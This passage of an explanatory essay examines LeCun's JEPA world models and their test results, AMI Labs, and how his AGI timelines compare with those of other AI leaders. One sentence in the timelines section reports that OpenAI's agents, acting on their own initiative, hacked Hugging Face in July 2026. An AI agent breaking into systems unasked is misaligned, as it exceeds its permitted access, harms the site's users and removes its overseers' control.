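The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a quantity's present value and its next one. Some unknown process, such as a camera, then scrambles the quantities, written z, into pixels. LeJEPA learns codes that change as little as possible between steps while keeping their bell-curve shape. If ρ is 0.9, a code that tracks z has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. The correlation falls to 0.81 for a quadratic distortion of z and 0.73 for a cubic one. Any distortion makes the code change more between steps, so the best code contains the true quantities, up to a rotation.

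The theorem gives JEPAs a guarantee that they previously lacked. But the paper also proves that, among worlds with independent quantities and simple added noise, the guarantee holds only if the quantities follow a bell curve. The paper responds that many useful quantities are sums of many small influences, which tend to produce bell curves. That is plausible for the speed of a crowd, but less plausible for whether a door is locked, which has only two possible values.

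*DSReg* (2026) points out that, because of the rotation, the theorem does not recover the individual quantities, so each number in the code may mix position with colour. This makes no difference if the robot only measures its distance from the goal, because rotation leaves distances unchanged. But a safety rule such as "keep the arm below this height" concerns a single quantity, and the planning theorem doesn't cover such rules unless somebody works out the rotation first.

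The other May preprint, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), presented a shared set of tests for world models and reported less favorable results. On Push-T, a simulated task in which the model has to push a block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time under familiar conditions. On a task with a cube and a robot arm, it succeeded 72% of the time, while a simple program that copied expert movements without a world model succeeded 84% of the time.

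The researchers then changed the colours in a harder version of Push-T, where LeWorldModel had succeeded 50.8% of the time. Its success rate fell to 6% when they changed the background colour and to 22% when they recoloured the block. They also found that the size of a model's prediction error was a poor predictor of whether its plan would work, which is a problem for a method that learns by reducing that error.

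Part of this seems to come from narrow training data. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (August 2026) found that models built on ready-made image encoders, which were trained on a far wider range of pictures, coped much better with new colours than LeWorldModel did. So LeCun can reasonably hope that more video will fix the problem with colours. But every model failed when the objects changed shape, because a new shape changes how objects push against each other, whereas a child who has pushed square blocks around has little trouble with a round one.

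### Rival ways to get a world model

Many researchers think AI needs world models but not JEPAs. They argue that a network trained to predict tokens or pixels will build a world model anyway, because understanding what produces the data is the best way to predict it. In a 2022 experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the numbers inside the network, and when they changed those numbers to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit it.

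Such models can also have flaws that don't show up in ordinary use. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when the researchers asked for detours, apparently because it had no accurate map. This supports LeCun's doubts about token prediction, but LeWorldModel had similar trouble with a new background, so neither way of training guarantees that a model learns how things work.

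Pixel prediction has also had successes. Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, learns a simulation of the game Minecraft from recorded play and then trains an agent inside it. The agent learned to find diamonds, which takes a long chain of steps, without practising in the real game. The task is longer than any in the V-JEPA 2 or LeWorldModel tests, though a video game is much more predictable than a real kitchen.

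The most direct challenge to LeCun comes from robot controllers like π0.5. Developers start with a language model that also reads images and train it further to output movements. If these controllers keep improving, LLMs will have proved a useful starting point for physical skills, the area where LeCun thinks they are weakest.

Some researchers now combine the approaches. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) fed V-JEPA 2's codes into a controller of this kind and raised its success rate by 7.4% on a standard set of simulated tasks. In a test with a real robot, the combined system beat the original with a fifth of the training examples. *VLA-JEPA* also learned from videos of people. It did no better than π0.5 at picking up bananas, but unlike π0.5, it opened the gripper and tried again when a grasp failed. These results suggest that JEPAs learn something from video that the other controllers miss. They also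 count against the claim that LLMs are a dead end, since the language model is still a large part of the system that controls the arm.

People use "world model" for all of these systems, which adds to the confusion. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in 蒋's article that the term has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks. She adds that researchers don't yet know what a world model should represent, or whether one would produce the flexible intelligence they want.

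### AMI Labs

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, exists to build these systems. It is based in Paris and led by chief executive Alexandre LeBrun, who previously co-founded the health-AI company Nabla. In March 2026 it announced $1.03 billion in funding from investors including Bezos Expeditions and Nvidia, according to AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026). The investment valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) notes that it was reportedly the largest seed round ever raised by a European start-up.

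AMI Labs' stated aims closely follow LeCun's definition of AMI. The company lists industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare among its intended uses. Mistakes in these areas can have serious consequences, so a planner with enforceable limits would be valuable.

LeCun's company has shown very little so far. In June it had no product and about a dozen staff, according to Tech Times. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta and now leads the company's work on world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, a competitor, already has a public platform that generates explorable 3D scenes.

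The main public evidence for JEPAs comes from outside AMI Labs. Meta produced V-JEPA 2, and LeWorldModel and the two May preprints list mostly university affiliations and none with AMI Labs. Investors have put a billion dollars behind a method whose published successes are short tasks with a robot arm and simple simulations. That is a reasonable way to fund research, but it is better evidence of their confidence in LeCun than of whether his method will work.

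## His timelines compared with those of other AI leaders

LeCun has no doubt that machines will match humans one day, so his disagreement with the rest of the industry is partly about when. His predictions are easy to misread because headlines conflate answers he has given to different questions over the years. A new architecture might work, or people might stop using LLMs, years before anyone builds human-level AI.

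### What LeCun has predicted

| Date | What he said | What he was forecasting | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | "clearly not in the next 5 years" | Earliest date for human-level AI | After December 2028 |
| October 2024 | At least a decade (paraphrase) | Human-level AI | 2034 or later |
| November 2024 | "quite possibly within a decade" | Human-level AI | Quite possibly by 2034 |
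| Around January 2025 | Several years, but not decades (paraphrase) | Human-level AI | Unclear |
| January 2025 | "within the next three to five years" | A new kind of AI architecture | 2028 to 2030 |
| July 2025 | "no less than five years" | Earliest date for being on a good path to human-level AI | July 2030 |
| July 2025 | "possibly within the next decade" | Human-level AI | Possibly by 2035 |
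| By November 2025 | About a decade (paraphrase) | World models maturing | About 2035 |
| May 2026 | About five years (paraphrase) | LLMs becoming obsolete for most uses | About 2031 |
| October 2026 | Progress will be gradual (paraphrase) | AI overtaking humans | None given |

The claim that LeCun once thought human-level AI was "decades" away seems to come from a reporter. PetaPixel's *Text-Based AI Won't Result in Human-Like Intelligence, Meta Exec Says* (2023) relays a CNBC story in which current systems are decades from "some semblance of sentience", which is different from human-level AI. The same article puts human-level AI only "years" away. In a post on 3 December 2023, quoted in DailyAI's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023), LeCun wrote that by "not any time soon" he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", which sets no upper limit.

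The October 2024 figure is also second-hand. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* gives three different forecasts: a decade in the headline, "at least a decade" in the text, and many years, "if not a full decade", in the last line. In an interview the same year, LeCun said "at least a decade and probably much more", which best fits the second. In November he called human-level AI quite possible within a decade and said his view was not very different from those of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, or Hassabis. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals* paraphrases him as telling a Johns Hopkins panel around the start of 2025 that it was several years off but not decades.

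LeCun discussed his timeline most fully in a July 2025 conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said human-level AI might arrive "fairly soon, possibly within the next decade". The shortest time he could imagine for "at least being on a good path" to it was five years, but he said it could be ten or more, and "probably more because it's almost always harder than we think". The summary above the transcript describes him as optimistic about reaching human-level AI "within 5-10 years", but he gave five years as the minimum for being on a good path to it, not for reaching it.

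He has been more optimistic about his own research. At Davos in January 2025, he said he expected a new paradigm for AI architectures within three to five years, according to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. In November 2025, Fortune reported that he thought world-model systems might take about a decade to mature. The two estimates are consistent if the new architecture appears around 2029 and takes several more years to become reliable. Human-level AI would then come around 2035 at the earliest, and LLMs would lose most of their uses some years earlier.

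### Whether his estimate has shortened

LeCun's timeline shortened a little in late 2024 and has hardly changed since. "At least a decade" rules out human-level AI before 2034, while "quite possibly within a decade" allows for it. But someone whose best guess was about ten years could use either phrase, depending on whether the person asking seemed too optimistic or too pessimistic.

His earliest date has, if anything, moved later. In December 2023 he ruled out human-level AI before the end of 2028. Nineteen months later he ruled out even being on a good path to it before mid-2030. He gave a minimum of five years both times, so his estimate hardly reflects what happened in between. His remark that people who expect AGI in a year or two are "completely delusional" also sets only a minimum, and a much weaker one.

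Most of these forecasts can't be scored yet, but one about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, partly can. ETCentric's *CES*, a report of a conversation with LeCun at the January 2025 trade show, concludes that agents will become ubiquitous, but not for 10 to 15 years. Less than two years later, many programmers hand work to agents every day. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, acting on their own initiative, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. LeCun could reply that he meant agents that can predict the consequences of their actions, and the hack hardly proves that OpenAI's agents can. Still, anyone who planned on a 10-to-15-year wait would have been unprepared.

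LeCun also predicted in 2023 that cat-level or dog-level AI would come before human-level AI. Nobody has built a robot that understands the physical world as well as a cat does, so in his view AI has yet to reach an important milestone. People who measure progress by AI's ability to prove theorems and write software don't expect it to reach that milestone on the way to human level.

LeCun gave no date in his most recent public remarks on the subject. 박 reports that in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people. This forecast is about how AI will progress, and is compatible with human-level AI arriving in almost any year.

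### What the others forecast

| Who | Date | Forecast | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2023 | 5 to 20 years | AI more intelligent than people |
| LeCun | July 2025 | Possibly within 10 years, probably more | All human capabilities, physical ones included |
| Altman | By January 2026 | Already starting to pass it | AGI, on the way to superintelligence |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Within 2 years | "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields |
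| Hassabis | January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | All human cognitive capabilities |
| Bengio | May 2026 | Within 10 years | Hyperintelligent machines that could wipe out humanity |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | The full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Legg | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | "Minimal AGI" |

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses "Minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks an ordinary person can.

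In January 2026 LeCun and Hassabis held similar views on timelines. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, puts them on the same side, against Amodei and Altman. Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. He gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. Later that week he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". His range of five to ten years was similar to the one LeCun gave the previous summer, but LeCun thought the true figure was probably above the top of his range.

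Nine months later, Hassabis had shortened his timeline, while LeCun's was unchanged. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". That meant roughly late 2028 to late 2029, compared with his earlier range of 2031 to 2036. He still set a high bar for AGI. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

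Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg sees about a two-in-three chance of minimal AGI within 13 months. Minimal AGI is an easier milestone, but Legg's forecast conflicts most directly with LeCun's view, because LeCun calls people who expect AGI that soon delusional.

Amodei's forecasts are more specific than most. At Davos he said that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in multiple fields within two, and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. The first forecast is very likely to fail, since it has a month left and companies still employ many software developers. The research forecast looks much more plausible after the autumn's results in mathematics, though that is only one field. He had also said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", as Fortune quoted in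 March 2025. That claim is nearly impossible to refute because "could" also allows for any later year.

Altman's position has changed the most. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away (3,000 days is a little over eight years), so LeCun could say that November that the two of them roughly agreed. By January 2026, according to Kahn, Altman was saying that AI had begun to slip past AGI towards superintelligence.

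Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, disagree strongly with him about AI's dangers, but all three could accept a forecast of the mid-2030s. Hinton's range, which he offered without much confidence, runs from 2028 to 2043, and LeCun's best guess falls well within it. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a warning Bengio gave in May 2026 that covers the years to 2036. The warning is about what might happen, so it needn't be Bengio's central estimate. Agreeing on a date would not lessen the three men's dispute over whether AI might kill everyone. Hinton also differs from LeCun about the route, because he doesn't share the view that LLMs have a built-in ceiling.

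### Definition, missing ideas and speed

LeCun's disagreement with other AI leaders is more about words in some cases than in others. With Altman, it is probably mostly about words. Nobody at OpenAI believes that ChatGPT can clear a table, and LeCun accepts that LLMs write good code, so the two could agree about nearly everything today's systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI has begun to arrive. Amodei's test of Nobel-level research also leaves out most of what LeCun cares about. A system could pass it next year without refuting LeCun's forecast, since he counts driving and housework as part of human-level AI.

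Comparing Hassabis with Legg gives a rough estimate of how much a stricter definition of human-level AI delays the predicted date. They work at the same company, see much the same evidence, and spoke within two months of each other. Legg, whose definition requires the abilities of an ordinary person, thinks the chances of reaching it before 2028 are better than even. Hassabis requires the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, and expects human-level AI about a year or two later. If the difference comes from the definitions alone, even a much stricter definition delays the date only slightly.

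Different definitions can't explain the gap of six years or more that has opened between LeCun's and Hassabis's timelines since January. Requiring physical skills might add more years to a forecast, because robots are so far behind, but LeCun's definition already included those skills when his range nearly matched Hassabis's.

Hassabis and LeCun both say that new ideas are needed, so that need doesn't explain their different timelines either, at least not in the obvious way. In Davos, Hassabis listed what current systems lack: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and improved reasoning and planning. LeCun's usual list is understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. The lists overlap heavily, and LeCun also asks for learning from few examples when he brings up the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours.

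LeCun and Hassabis disagree about what to do with the LLM. Hassabis, who leads the development of Gemini, expects to reach AGI from roughly where Google is now, with one or two more breakthroughs. LeCun wants a system with a different core that uses an LLM to turn its thoughts into language. When Thompson asked whether LLMs would never reach human intelligence, LeCun answered that something will get there, and "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". If Google added a good long-term memory and a planner to Gemini, Hassabis would call the result the next version of Gemini, while LeCun might well consider it the new architecture he had been asking for.

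That leaves speed as the main difference between these two. LeCun argues mainly from history. He told Axios in May 2026 that AI researchers have repeatedly been too optimistic about when machines would overtake people, and that he expects obstacles nobody has noticed yet. This is a good reason for caution, and it would have been a useful guide for most of the field's history. It has been less reliable lately. In 2024, for example, LeCun himself listed mathematics among the things LLMs are not good for.

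LeCun's timeline also depends on whether AI can help find the missing ideas. Ten years is a sensible guess for a few conceptual breakthroughs if humans have to make them at the usual pace. If AI systems can already do original mathematics, they may be able to do some of the research on memory, planning or even JEPAs, and the same breakthroughs could take much less time. LeCun's estimates for human-level AI date from 2025 and earlier, before the results that make this possibility worth taking seriously. His remark in Seoul about gradual progress suggests that he isn't persuaded, but he gave no reason to think research will continue at its old pace. If Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level research came true, it would undermine LeCun's timeline even if LeCun were right that LLMs are the wrong design.

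### Who gains from which forecast

LeCun thinks the short timelines are partly salesmanship. "Don't listen to CEOs," he said in the same Axios interview, which the trade publication Capacity quotes, because they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. This argument has some merit, since forecasts of imminent AGI help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computers and energy. The labs need that money to keep coming because, by LeCun's account in TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026), they lose money and investors pay for most people's use of AI. Jensen Huang, who predicted in late 2023 that AI would match human intelligence within five years, also has a financial interest, since his company, Nvidia, sells the chips.

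But LeCun also has a commercial interest in his timeline, just as OpenAI has in its shorter one. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than a billion dollars on the premise that LLMs will fall short of human-level AI. If LLMs reach that level by 2029, an architecture that matures in 2035 will be worth much less.

LeCun held these views before he had this incentive. He wrote "clearly not in the next 5 years" while working for Meta, which was spending heavily on LLMs, and he told the audience at Davos that his scepticism made him unpopular there. He has had a stake for longer in his own research programme, which he published in 2022, but scientists generally prefer their own ideas. The labs' leaders don't simply follow their incentives either. Hassabis had as strong a commercial incentive in January 2026 as in the previous October, but in January he said "nowhere near".

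LeCun's October interview with Forlini complicates the charge of salesmanship. He said that when Amodei and Altman talk about AI killing everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", so marketing is presumably not their motive. He instead called Amodei "completely deluded" and blamed "paranoia" among lab employees who follow effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the risks of AI. Amodei denies being an adherent, and Anthropic says that its staff hold a diverse range of views. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in September that employees there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon may be wrong about how many do, but a sincere belief is not a sales pitch, and this one implies that those who hold it expect very powerful AI within about four years.

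At the VivaTech conference in 2026, LeCun described something closer to herd behaviour. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said the labs poach one another's engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying anything else. This seems more plausible than deliberate exaggeration, since people surrounded by colleagues who share a view may well become too sure of it. It could explain some of the confidence at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it fits Hinton less well. He left Google to speak freely about the risks, and his range of 5 to 20 years begins about where LeCun's first forecast ends.
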